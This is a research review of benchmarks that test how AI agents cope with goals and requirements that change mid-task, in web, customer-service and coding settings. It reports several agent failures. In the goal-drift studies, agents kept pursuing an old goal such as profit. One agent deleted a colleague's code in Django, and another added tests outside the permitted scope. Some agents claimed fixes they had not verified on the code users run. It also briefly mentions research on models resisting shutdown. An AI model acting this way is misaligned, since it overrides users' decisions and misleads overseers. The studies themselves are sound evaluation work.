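- Task success rate is 0.25 × information + 0.45 × actions + 0.30 × conduct. These terms are the shares of required facts the agent gave, required actions it took, and rules of conduct it followed, such as checking the customer's identity before unlocking a card.
- Tool use efficiency is 0.6*T* + 0.4*P*, where *T* is the share of tool calls that ran successfully and *P* is the share with valid inputs.
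- Tool-call redundancy is the share of calls that exactly repeat another within three turns, or that exceed two calls to the same function in one batch.
- Goal-shift recovery time is the number of conversational turns from a change of goal until the agent acknowledges it, until it first uses a relevant tool, and until it achieves the new goal. If the customer changes goals at turn 10 and these events happen at turns 12, 13 and 15, the recovery times are 2, 3 and 5.

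The main result is a recovery rate derived from the last measure. An agent counts as having recovered if it acknowledges the new goal and doesn't hand the customer over to a human, even if it never uses a tool or achieves the goal.

| Model | Airline, older tasks | Airline, new tasks | Banking | Retail, older tasks | Retail, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.6% | 92.2% | 79.3% | 91.9% | 88.0% |
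| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.7% | 79.2% | 58.5% | 89.5% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.1% | Not assessed | 57.7% | 67.8% | 53.5% |

The older tasks reuse scenarios from an earlier benchmark. These figures come from the appendix, which conflicts with the paper's summary in places. The summary compares GPT-4o's 92.2% on the new airline tasks with 48.6% for Gemini, but according to the appendix, the team didn't have enough credits to assess Gemini's recovery on those tasks.

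An agent with a high recovery rate may still not have done the work. On the new airline tasks, Claude recovered less often than GPT-4o but had a higher task success rate, 69.9% compared with 59.5%. The success rate gives partial credit, so on some of the new tasks it was between 40% and 60% while a stricter measure of full completion was zero.

The other two measures are less useful for judging how agents handle a change. All three models scored above 95% on tool use efficiency. Redundancy varied far more, and on the new retail tasks 591 of GPT-4o's 663 tool calls counted as redundant. Many were probably wasteful, but the measure also counts sensible repeats, such as checking an order again after the customer's plans change.

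The bigger weakness is that many of the changes don't happen mid-task. The simulated customer typically moves to the next goal after four turns on the current one, after the agent has resolved something, or when the agent asks whether there is anything else. In the paper's sample conversation, the customer's first message asks the agent to unlock a card and then dispute a charge, so moving on to the dispute isn't a change of mind. The agent unlocks the card, but the software rejects the dispute. She then asks about limits on wire transfers. The agent has no suitable tool for this and passes her to a human. Handing her over may well be right, but under the benchmark's rule it can't count as a recovery.

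*IHBench* (Tang and Smola, 2026), a newer test, had customers interrupt a voice agent while it was still speaking, partway through a set procedure. The agent had to deal with the interruption and then resume without repeating what the customer had already heard. Models with private weights were consistently more robust than those with public weights. As conversations grew longer, the performance of models with public weights worsened about 3.3 times as fast.

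### New instructions on the web

Zou and colleagues tested how agents that navigate websites handle additions, corrections and retractions from users. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on working copies of a forum, a shop, a map, a code-sharing site and a store's management system. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an opening request that was incomplete, wrong or too restrictive, and a message that fixed it.

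The agent first works through the opening request alone. The researchers count its actions, replay the first 60% of them, add the message, and let the agent continue from there. They then measure how quickly it completes the corrected task with a success curve:

SR(*k*) = (1/*N*) Σ 1[τᵢ ≤ *k*]

Here *N* is the number of tasks, and τᵢ is the number of actions the agent takes after the message before it succeeds on task *i*. The bracket is 1 if τᵢ is at most *k* and 0 otherwise. SR(10) is the share of tasks the agent completes within ten actions of the message.

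With additions, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 50% within ten actions and 55% within thirty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 40% to 44%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33% to 38%. The curves were nearly flat after the first ten actions, so an agent that hadn't adapted by then rarely did later.

The next table compares the final success rates of agents that received the message with those of agents that never received it but still had to complete the corrected task. The percentages come from the paper's counts of successes and failures.

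| Model | Addition: without → with message | Correction: without → with message | Retraction: without → with message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
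| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

Agents that didn't receive a correction hardly ever succeeded, since they were working on the wrong request. Agents that didn't receive a retraction did much better, because a result that meets a dropped condition can still be right. For example, a hotel with a gym can still suit a user who no longer needs one. InterruptBench was designed so that every message would be necessary for the right answer, but Opus completed 30% of the retraction tasks without the message, so some of the messages evidently weren't necessary.

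A message can also worsen an agent's performance. Of the 21 tasks Mistral completed without the retraction, it failed 10 after receiving it. Some of these failures may be due to ordinary variation between runs.

The timing of the message affected models differently. Opus completed 47% of tasks when the message came 20% of the way through, and between 55% and 57% when it came later. Sonnet's completion rate fell from 47% at the earliest point to 42% at the latest. Zou and colleagues conclude that larger models make good use of earlier work, while smaller ones are hindered by it. This may be right, but some of the data for the smaller models must be wrong, because Haiku's results at three of the four points are identical to DeepSeek's on every website, and Mistral's at the last point are identical to Qwen's.

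In a harder version, the opening request needed three changes of mixed types. Opus succeeded on 5.5% of tasks with none of the messages, 21.2% with one, 36.4% with two and 41.8% with all three, the best score of any model. DeepSeek succeeded on one fewer task with three messages than with two.

Each message gave the agent information it needed, so its score should rise even if it handled every interruption equally badly. The scores therefore don't show that agents get better at adapting with practice. The comparison with agents that never received the message has the same problem, since it mixes the benefit of the information with the disadvantage of receiving it late.

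To separate the two, the researchers would have needed to give an agent the complete request at the start. If Opus had then succeeded on 60% of tasks, its 55% after a mid-task addition would be very good, but if it had succeeded on 90%, the interruption would have lowered its success rate considerably. This test would have been easy to add because the original 165 tasks were complete requests with the same correct answers, but the paper's appendices don't include it.

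InterruptBench also judges only the final result and doesn't separately score the agent's response to a change, as Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Async-RBench*. An agent might handle the change correctly and then fail at something unrelated, or acknowledge the change but leave an old setting in place, as one agent did with the starting point of a map route.

### The missing comparison, with newer models

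Zhang, Zhou and colleagues made the missing comparison in *DynaRev* (October 2026). Their benchmark has 181 web tasks with about seven requirements each on average, and the user reveals or changes some requirements as the agent works. Some changes are conditional. For example, a user who asked for a daytime flight might accept an overnight one if daytime flights cost over $150 more, so the agent has to check prices before it knows which instruction applies.

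For 30 of the tasks that involved only additions, the researchers also gave the agents all the requirements at the start. Across the five models, delivering the requirements gradually improved the result in 32% of cases, worsened it in 28%, and made no difference in 40%. The last two columns of the table show the change in requirements met, in percentage points, when the agent learned them gradually.

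| Model | All 181 tasks: fully completed | All 181 tasks: requirements met | Gradual delivery: website navigation | Gradual delivery: long research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.5% | 73.5% | −13.3 | +10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 43.1% | 69.8% | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.5% | 68.1% | −10.7 | −16.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 39.2% | 60.4% | +16.1 | +11.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 28.2% | 59.8% | +7.9 | +12.2 |

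Gradual delivery can help by dividing a long task into stages, but it can also cause rework and use up the agent's 100 allowed actions. Opus 5.5 did worse on both kinds of task, but there were only 15 tasks of each kind, so results for a single model are uncertain. The comparison also leaves out corrections and conditional changes, which are more likely to make finished work wrong. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was both a competitor and the grader, which might explain its narrow lead in completed tasks.

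A 2025 experiment found a much larger drop in performance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that spreading instructions over several turns lowered the performance of 15 models by 39% on average, across more than 200,000 simulated conversations. But those models had no tools and no files to revise, so the difference from DynaRev doesn't show how much newer models have improved.

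DynaRev also suggests that agents that acknowledge a change may be only slightly more likely to carry it out. The agents responded appropriately right after about two-thirds of the changes. Opus 5.5 went on to meet 68% of the changed requirements when it had done so, and 63% when it hadn't. For software work, *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) similarly reports that agents often implement the newest request but leave earlier ones unfinished.

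Zhang and colleagues send each message when the agent reaches a certain stage, such as seeing the first search results. On a sample of tasks, the first message came 57% of the way through on average, close to InterruptBench's fixed 60%. But the standard deviation was 28.5 percentage points, and the timing often differed widely between agents on the same task. A message sent at the 60% point may reach one agent while it is still searching and another while it is writing its answer.

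The researchers also used DeepSeek to test different ways of handling a change on a subset of the tasks. Combining all the instructions so far into one updated request raised the share of requirements met from 64.7% to 71.8%, and the agent needed fewer actions. Resetting the browser lowered the share to 58.6%, and doing both lowered it to 52.5%. Apparently, a clean statement of the task helped the agent, but having to find everything again hurt it more.

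An agent can also receive information piecemeal from its own sub-agents. In 200 tasks, Zeng and colleagues sent the lead agent its sub-agents' reports either one at a time while it worked or all together at the end. All nine agents completed fewer tasks when the reports came one at a time, averaging 26.0% compared with 29.7% when they came together. The researchers also scored whether each agent changed what it had to, kept valid work, avoided forbidden actions, repeated the necessary checks and got the right result. Scores ranged from 19.2 to 45.1 out of 100. Telling three of the agents to rebuild their plan after every report raised their scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points.

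### Changing only the order

In a direct test of reprioritization, an agent would receive two tasks and, partway through the first, a message to switch to the second. The test would check whether the agent switched, finished the second task, and returned to the first without losing any of its requirements. None of the three main experiments does this, although Rana and colleagues give reprioritization as a reason for building their benchmark.

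The requests to hurry in Wu and colleagues' experiment come close to testing a change in priorities, since they change how much effort a task should get. A model that panics fails to handle that change because it stops reasoning when asked to work faster. But the model has only one problem to solve, so the experiment can't test whether it would choose the right task to do first.

Switch-SWE, the coding test in which agents work on several unfinished tasks, comes closer in another way. The requirements of the main task stay the same while the work around it changes. Claude Opus 5 had the highest completion rate without interruptions, at 53.5%, but fell to 41.5% with them. GLM-5.3 fell only from 49% to 43%, which put it ahead of Opus 5. However, the test software tells the agent which task to work on at every stage, so the agent doesn't have to interpret a new priority or remember to return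 to an earlier task.

Chang and colleagues also found that completion fell more when interruptions were unrelated. The average drop was 8.1 percentage points when the other tasks involved files in the same folders, and 14.9 points when they involved files elsewhere. The two groups contained different main tasks, so something else may explain the gap. If the pattern holds for office work, Priya's agent should handle a switch from the March claims to the April ones better than a switch to the board papers.

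*CORPGEN* (2026) simulates an office worker with more than 45 tasks in progress over several hours, and lists the burden of reprioritizing among the reasons agents fail. Its scaffold raised the completion rate from 4.3% to as much as 15.2%. The scaffold addresses several problems at once, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from better handling of priorities.

The scaffold can also decide which task to do first. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026) simulated a company in which urgent events, such as equipment failures, arrive during routine work. A model rates each new task as low, medium or high priority. The scaffold combines this rating with the task's age and progress, and at set stopping points it can pause the current task for a more important one. This cut waiting time for high-priority tasks by 14%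 to 75%.

A scaffold like this could get Priya's April claims started sooner, as long as the model rated them correctly. But waiting time measures only how soon urgent work begins, not whether the agent still applies the £20 rule when it returns to the March claims.

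## Tests in which requirements and files change during software work

Mid-task changes are convenient to test in software because automated checks can show whether an agent met a new requirement and whether its earlier work still runs. Two tests from October 2026 seem to contradict each other. In one, agents did better when the user revealed the requirements gradually rather than all at the start. In the other, agents mostly failed tasks they could otherwise have finished when something changed partway through.

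### Requirements that arrive in stages

The first test is FeatureLoop, from *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*. It has 61 tasks in 34 existing software projects, and each task has one goal, split into two to eight stages. In one example, a user of the drawing program Excalidraw first wants a menu for growing a diagram from a selected shape. Next she wants the menu to create a second shape, joined to the first by an arrow. Then she wants the arrow to follow when she drags either shape, and three more stages lead up to blur effects and clipping. Every earlier requirement still applies, so the arrow must still follow the shapes after the agent has added blur.

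Software plays the user. After each turn, it runs the checks and then either makes a new request, such as the moving arrow, or reports that something it already asked for doesn't work, such as an arrow that stays behind when the user drags the shape. It skips any part of the next request that already works, and it describes errors as a user would see them.

Twelve models, all using Claude Code as the scaffold, attempted every task in three settings. In the first, they received all the requirements at once. In the second, the requests came one stage at a time. In the third, the user also reported errors, and the agent had up to two attempts per stage to fix them. All three settings used the same starting code and final checks.

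| Model | Completed, all at once | Completed, in stages | Completed, in stages with error reports | Error reports per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% | 2.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% | 1.89 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 54.1% | 70.5% | 1.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.6% | 57.4% | 70.5% | 2.07 |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% | 2.82 |
| Hy3 | 21.3% | 32.8% | 36.1% | 4.03 |
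| Average of all 12 | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% | 2.35 |

All twelve models did better when given the requirements in stages than when given the full list, even though they couldn't plan for most of the later requirements. Of the 147 groups of requirements after the first stage, 85 depended on information that the user hadn't yet given or the agent couldn't yet have discovered.

Staged requests let the agent concentrate on one thing at a time, but they also give it more turns. An agent given the full list stops when it judges that it has finished, while staged requests bring it back to the code about twice more, and it may then notice old mistakes. The three settings don't separate these effects, but a test could do so by giving an agent the full list and then telling it twice to check its work.

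Error reports raised the average again but increased token use per run by 47.2%. GPT-6 Astra and Hy3 each completed only two more tasks with error reports than without, but for different reasons. Astra had already completed most of its tasks, while Hy3 received twice as many reports and made little use of them.

### Repairs that fall short

When the newest request contained new information, agents implemented it at the first attempt 77.3% of the time. They had much more trouble getting all the requirements to work together. Only 15.4% of the stages that failed at first became fully correct within two repair attempts, even though the user had described the error. When an agent fixed one requirement, another was still unmet in 20.9% of cases. Of the requirements that had once worked, 11.4% failed at a later check.

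Still, 64.1% of tasks ended successfully, because many stages never fail, and when two repairs don't work, the user moves on to the next request and the agent can fix the old fault later. The failed stages probably also come mostly from the hardest tasks. Given the 15.4% figure, a manager should expect to look at a faulty piece of work more than twice.

In 75.3% of failed runs, the agent hadn't properly checked what the user would run. Some agents made no such check, and others tested a helper function or a stand-in. In one case, the agent's test showed that a new routine merged data correctly, but the live service still used the old behavior. Similarly, Tom's agent could report that the payment bug is fixed after testing a function that the shop's checkout page never calls.

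On the hardest tasks, which no model completed, 32.4% of failures came from parts of a program handling the same information inconsistently, compared with 2.6% on tasks that at least one model completed. For example, a drawing program might show a blur effect on the screen but leave it out of the exported image. An agent that checks only the screen will miss the error.

Two models can complete the same share of tasks and still suit different managers. DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash both completed 70.5% of tasks. V4 repaired about twice the share of failed stages that V4.1 did, but V4.1 broke less of what already worked. A manager who checks the agent's work every hour might prefer V4, and one who checks once a day might prefer V4.1.

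### Users who find fault as they go

An earlier paper, *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, June 2026), found the opposite of FeatureLoop's main result. It took 75 programming tasks with complete written requirements and had a simulated user reveal those requirements gradually. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 50.7% of the tasks when given the full requirements upfront and 26.7% when working with the simulated user. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7% and took almost four times as many steps. Newer models have since replaced both.

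The simulated user imitates the most common type of user in a large set of recorded programming sessions: a senior developer who writes short, casual messages and raises objections to the result one at a time. The simulated user can search the agent's files before replying. One of the longest sessions had 27 user messages and over a thousand agent steps.

This user invalidates finished work more often than FeatureLoop's user does. He approves a rough plan, lets the agent build, and only then says that a function needs another name or must also return an error, so the agent has to guess and then correct its guesses. In 287 failed runs, about a third of the identified faults were requirements from an earlier message that the agent never implemented, and about another third were technical mistakes. In one run, the user wanted the software to notify any message-queue consumer that lost its place.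 He later asked for a way to promote another consumer by hand, and the agent's code for this left out the notification.

The simulated user caused some of the drop, though. About 12% of the faults involved a requirement that the user never mentioned. Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a neutral user, which stated the requirements when the agent asked. Opus 4.8 completed 29.3% of the tasks with the neutral user and 22.7% with the fault-finding user in the same comparison. So most of the fall from 50.7% occurred even with the neutral user, perhaps because it left out or reworded details that the final checks required.

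The choice of model to play the user affected the results about as much as the simulated user's manner did. Opus 4.8 completed 22.7% of the tasks when Opus 4.7 played the fault-finding user and 30.7% when GPT-5.5 did. The halving of the success rate is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of gradual requests alone.

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stayed closer to real users. It rebuilt 109 tasks from a pool of 11,260 recorded sessions and based each simulated user on what the real user wanted and when they stepped in. Four people compared simulated sessions with real ones and mistook the simulated session for the real one 46% of the time, which is close to guessing.

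Opus 4.8 completed 63% of these tasks and needed 1.38 corrections per task, counting a gentle hint as a fifth of a correction. MiniMax-2.7 completed 40% and needed 2.17. Across seven models, those that completed more tasks generally needed fewer corrections (a correlation of −0.92). Part of this correlation is automatic, because the user corrects an agent when its work is wrong, and weaker models make more mistakes. The models tested in FeatureLoop fit the pattern only loosely. Kimi K3 needed slightly fewer error reports than GPT-6 Astra, although it completed far fewer tasks without them.

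Which model ranks first can also depend on how users specify and develop what they want. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) found this in *SWE-WhatIf*, when they replayed 89 recorded sessions with new agents and ranked five models. Sixteen people also replayed their own past sessions, and 14 of them changed their ranking of the models afterwards. A team choosing an agent may learn more from replaying a few of its own projects than from a published score.

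### One saved state, continued twice

In FeatureLoop, SWE-INTERACT and SWE-Together, the user writes only when the agent has stopped or asked for a reply. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead makes its changes while the agent is still working. An agent that fails after such a change might have failed anyway, so the paper compares two continuations of the same work.

1. The agent starts a programming task in the ordinary way.
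2. After a set number of actions, the test software saves the conversation, the files, the available tools and the settings.
3. It restores this saved state twice. One copy continues without any change. In the other, something changes, such as a colleague's code, the rules for using a tool, or the goal.
4. Separate checks determine whether each copy succeeds. The changed copy has to meet the requirements in force after the change and keep all earlier work that is still valid.

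The test has 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 kinds of change. Each scenario's change comes at nine different points, so each of the 17 agents has 1,080 scheduled pairs of continuations. The researchers accepted a change only if ignoring it could ruin an otherwise successful run, and only if the agent could still succeed with the tools it had.

Four measures summarize the results. For each pair, let *C* be 1 if the unchanged copy succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let *S* be the same for the changed copy. Let *P* be 1 if the agent verifiably finished before the change was due.

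- **Clean success** is the average of *C*.
- **Shifted success** is the average of *S*.
- **Paired success** is the average of max(*C* × *S*, *P*). An agent earns it by succeeding in both copies, or by finishing early.
- **Retention** is the sum of *C* × *S* divided by the sum of *C*. It is the share of successes without the change that the agent repeats with the change.

All four give each kind of change the same weight.

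| Model | Clean success | Shifted success | Paired success | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.35% | 24.79% | 20.34% | 30.20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.01% | 18.33% | 16.88% | 26.02% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.76% | 16.09% | 14.78% | 26.54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.22% | 12.56% | 11.30% | 23.94% |
| Kimi K3 | 31.41% | 12.09% | 8.20% | 25.12% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20.50% | 7.97% | 7.10% | 34.63% |

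GPT-6 Astra succeeds in 67.35% of pairs without the change and retains 30.20% of those successes. Multiplying the two gives 20.34%, the same as its paired success, so finishing early added practically nothing to its score. Its shifted success is 4.45 points higher than its paired success because in some pairs Astra succeeded with the change but failed without it.

Such pairs are possible because a model can act differently each time, even from the same saved state. Some of Astra's lost successes must therefore be bad luck. SWE-Shift has no second unchanged copy to show how many, but repeated runs by Wu and colleagues give a rough idea. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 63% of single runs and succeeded twice in a row on 52% of tasks, so it repeated about 83% of its successes. If Astra is about as consistent, it would lose roughly one success in six by chance, but it lost seven in ten.

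More capable agents didn't necessarily retain more of their successes. Kimi K2.6 had the highest retention of the 17 agents, although it completed only a fifth of the tasks when nothing changed. Clearing the old conversation or allowing more tokens helped the five agents tested that way, but their paired success all stayed below 18%.

### When the change comes, and what it affects

Late changes hurt the strongest agents most. Astra's paired success was 20 percentage points lower when changes came at the last three points in the schedule than at the first three. For Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the difference was about 12 to 15 percentage points. Several weaker agents did slightly better with late changes, though their success rates were too low to fall much. The schedule is based on the number of actions an agent has taken, so at the same point one agent may still be reading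 code while another is testing its repair.

Claude Opus 4.5 showed no such decline in InterruptBench, but unlike many of SWE-Shift's changes, the messages there never made finished work wrong. An agent that has written most of its fix has more to reconsider when a colleague rewrites the surrounding code.

The kind of change made an even bigger difference than the timing.

| What changes | What the agent has to do | Paired success |
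|---|---|---|
| The user adds code where the agent is working | Keep the user's code and finish the task | Kimi K3 63.5%, Claude Fable 5.1 60.8% |
| A colleague changes code that the agent's code relies on indirectly | Take the change into account and preserve it | GPT-6 Astra 57.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol 39.3% |
| An outside operation turns out differently from what its response suggested | Check the record and undo only what it may undo | GPT-6 Astra 22.1%, GLM-5.3-Flash 18.5%, 13 agents at zero |
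| A hidden constraint becomes visible | Meet it under the same goal | Claude Fable 5.1 16.2%, GPT-6 Astra 14.9%, 13 agents at zero |
| A running process, lock or cache changes | Work with the new one without harming others | MiMo V2.5-Pro 0.6%, 16 agents at zero |
| The rules for a tool or session change | Find and use the current rules | All 17 agents at zero |
| A test result or other evidence refers to an earlier state | Get fresh evidence before relying on it | All 17 agents at zero |

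Agents did best when somebody had changed code they were about to edit, because the change was hard to miss, and worst when the files looked the same but something outside them had changed.

Revised goals are the closest thing in SWE-Shift to a manager changing her mind. The agent has to follow the new goal and keep any parts of the old one that still apply. Huang and colleagues don't discuss the overall results for this kind of change, but Astra's other scores imply an average of about 25% across revised goals and five other kinds of change. Its score for revised goals alone could be much lower.

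They describe two cases, both with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the agent had to make a program skip its search for duplicate code when a setting was zero, and the revised goal added that the program shouldn't even read the files then. The agent stopped the reads, but the program still ran its comparison elsewhere. In the other, the revised goal limited how often a documentation tool could process each file, and the agent's solution dropped an entry that belonged in the documentation.

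In both cases the agent was working under the current goal rather than continuing with the old one. It also failed both tasks when the goal stayed the same, so these cases can't show how much the revision hurt its performance. Neither case is a reprioritization, since none of SWE-Shift's 12 kinds of change affects only the order of the work.

The agent failed differently in two cancellation cases, where an outside operation had already taken effect when the cancellation arrived. It read the record, reversed the operation and confirmed that the reversal had worked, but still failed, partly because it hadn't put the project's files in the required state. Priya's agent would make a similar mistake if it cancelled Omar's hotel and got the refund but left the trip in his calendar.

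### Whether the checks are too strict

SWE-Shift counts a run on either copy as a success only if it passes every check that applies. Runs on the changed copy must also pass checks on whether the agent recovered properly and looked at the new state before editing. Suppose an agent passes any check 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would pass a set of five checks in 59% of runs and a set of seven in 48%, so two extra checks alone would lower its score by 11 points. Astra's score fell by almost 43 points, and some of that drop may come from the extra checks.

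A zero also doesn't by itself show that the change caused the failure. Paired success requires the agent to succeed in the unchanged copy too, so an agent that can't do the task at all scores zero regardless of the change. Huang and colleagues describe four cases from the two kinds of change on which all 17 agents scored zero, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed all four without the change.

In the full set of 24 detailed cases, Sol succeeded in 11 without the change and in 4 with it. In five of the seven cases where it succeeded only without the change, its code still passed the checks for the original task, so a team that ran only those checks instead of applying the strict rule would have accepted the work.

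Some of these five failures would cause real trouble. In the web framework Django, a colleague adds a way to control when the program may combine two database changes. The agent uses it at first, then deletes it while finishing its own fix, and all 39 original tests pass. In Fluentd, a program that collects logs, the agent's code accepts a confirmation from a worker process that has already been replaced.

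Others look more like breaches of procedure. In scikit-learn, a machine learning library, a reviewer wants one item listed right after another. The agent puts it there but also adds a test, which is outside the permitted scope, though many managers would be happy with the result. In the web framework Express, the repair works, but the source of the agent's evidence belongs to a different session, and the agent never corrects it. This is careless, but it does no visible harm to the code.

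The scenarios are also harder than an average day's changes, because the researchers chose only changes that could ruin the work if ignored, and many real changes can be ignored without ruining it. Of the 30 mid-task messages that Qi and colleagues examined, ten didn't change the task at all. Astra's shifted success of 24.79% therefore doesn't mean that three-quarters of a team's changes would derail an agent.

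The objection is therefore correct that SWE-Shift exaggerates the problem, though nobody has measured by how much. But the exaggeration doesn't account for the whole drop. All 17 agents did worse after a change, chance explains only a small part of Astra's loss, and the deleted code in Django is a failure by any standard.

### Why stages help and changes hurt

In FeatureLoop, each new request adds to the earlier work without invalidating it. When the user asks for blur, the menu and the moving arrow are still right, and the agent can build on them. The request also arrives between turns, as a message the agent will certainly read. In SWE-Shift, a change arrives during the work and can invalidate what the agent has already read, planned or written. The change may come as a message, but it may also appear only in the files or in the response to a query the agent must think to make.

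The tests don't fully separate these two differences. SWE-INTERACT suggests that lost work matters even when every message arrives between turns, since its user often contradicts what the agent has just built. In DynaRev, by contrast, giving requirements gradually did no clear harm when users only added to them.

Results on SWE-Shift's hidden constraints suggest that agents also need to notice when requirements change. The constraints add detail to the goal without changing it, much as in FeatureLoop, yet 13 of the 17 agents scored zero. One agent had to improve how a mathematics program displays Greek letters with numbers. It widened the rule for recognizing letters, added a test, and finished without looking up the current requirements. It also failed the same task without the change, so the new constraint can't be the whole explanation. But an agent can't meet a constraint it never reads,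 so a manager who updates a shared specification should also message the agent about the update.

A message may not be enough to keep an agent on track when somebody edits its files directly. In *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user makes a plausible edit to task-relevant code that conflicts with completing the task, and sends a message that fits the situation. According to a comment on the paper's page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and papers, the resulting drop in success comes from the edit, not the message, and persists on longer tasks. Some agents keep the conflicting code, while others replace it without rereading enough of the project or testing the result.

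SWE-Touch and SWE-Shift require opposite responses to another person's edit. In SWE-Touch, the edit conflicts with the task and the agent has to resolve the conflict, while in SWE-Shift, a colleague's edit is valid and has to stay. An agent that always restores its own version will delete useful work, as in the Django case, and one that always defers to the latest edit will leave the program broken. The agent has to find out what the edit was for, which sometimes requires asking the person who made it.

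## Why agents keep acting on the old task, and what helps

One task in InterruptBench, which tests how agents handle mid-task messages on websites, asks an agent to compare walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University. The agent opens the directions page, fills in the starting point and clicks "Go". Then the user adds that the trip should start at Randyland, a local landmark. As Zou and colleagues describe it, a good agent changes the "From" field, has the website recalculate both routes, and reports the new difference. A failing agent acknowledges the message but leaves the old address in the field, so it reports times for the old route.

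Four faults could produce that answer. The model may have misunderstood the message, perhaps by taking Randyland for a stop along the way. It may have understood the message but given more weight to the earlier steps about downtown than to one new sentence. It may have planned the right route but left the old address on the website. Or it may have tried to change the field, failed, and reported the times without checking which route they belonged to. The user sees the same wrong number in every case, but a clearer message would help only with the first fault.

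### Goal drift

Goal drift is researchers' term for an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal over long work. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured it with agents that managed a simulated stock portfolio. In one setting, the agent's final goal was to keep carbon emissions low, but its instructions told it to pursue profit first, until the fund reached a certain value. The agent had to notice when this happened, switch to buying low-emission stocks, and sell the high-emission ones it held. The instructions explicitly mentioned the sale.

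The researchers scored two kinds of drift. For drift through action, they compared the agent's purchases with those of an agent that had the emissions goal from the start. If the comparison agent puts 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks and the agent that had to switch goals puts in 60%, the agent that switched scores 0.2. Drift through inaction is the extra share of the final portfolio that is still in the wrong stocks.

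Three of the four models, all since superseded, drifted substantially, and drifted more the longer they had pursued profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it held on to a few old ones. The models consistently drifted more by failing to act than by acting. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely the right stocks after the switch, but sold fewer of the wrong ones the longer the profit phase had lasted. Priya's agent would make the same mistake if it booked Omar's train but didn't cancel his flight.

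The models did much better when their goal stayed the same and other people's emails merely urged them to abandon it. With firmly worded instructions, they hardly drifted. An agent can therefore look very steady in a test where it only has to continue the same task.

Arike and colleagues also tested possible causes of the drift. They first replaced the profit phase with one long, meaningless message, which left the instructions just as far back in the prompt. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance alone doesn't explain it. They then replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, and drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier actions, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

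In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure from emails and news, the newer models showed practically no drift over 30 simulated quarters. But several strayed from the goal when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had already drifted. In the longest test, most of them named the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but didn't sell the old ones. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned fully to the goal within ten quarters. A team that moves a half-finished job to a better model may therefore pass on the old model's mistakes along with its history. The effect depends on the task, though. Most of the models recovered fully in a second simulation, where they decided the order of a queue of emergency patients.

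Menon and colleagues also reversed an agent's goal. After it had pursued profit for 15 quarters, they edited its standing instructions to make low emissions the goal instead. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched. The researchers changed the old text in place and sent no message, so the models that kept pursuing profit may not have detected the change. This is a harder test than Priya's agent would face, since her message arrives as new text at the end of the prompt.

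Whether an agent follows an instruction also depends on its content. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents are much more likely to break a rule that goes against values they strongly favor, such as security and privacy, than a rule that supports them. This shouldn't affect Priya's £20 rule, but it might affect a rule that everyone in the office may open the receipts folder. Researchers have also studied whether models resist being stopped, but resistance isn't needed to explain any of the failures here.

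*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted users' reports of failed delegation and found that only 0.5% concerned a failure to adapt when circumstances changed, while 13.0% concerned broken instructions and 11.5% a departure from the expected course of the work. The 0.5% figure may be too low, because some users probably report an ignored change as a broken instruction. Agents evidently also stray from tasks that nobody has changed.

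### The pull of the next step

Sometimes an agent's surroundings make the next step so obvious that the task hardly affects what it does. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) saved moments from three simulations, replaced the task description with "xxxx", and let the model either act or ask what the task was. GPT-5.6 Sol acted anyway in 81.3% of its responses in a simulated household, 94.6% in an online shop and 36.7% in a science laboratory. In the household, it acted 99.7% of the time when the history made the next step obvious (for example, putting down an object it had just carried to a shelf), but only 28.9% of the time when it still had a choice to make.

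In the map example, the website has already computed two routes, and the obvious next step is to report them.

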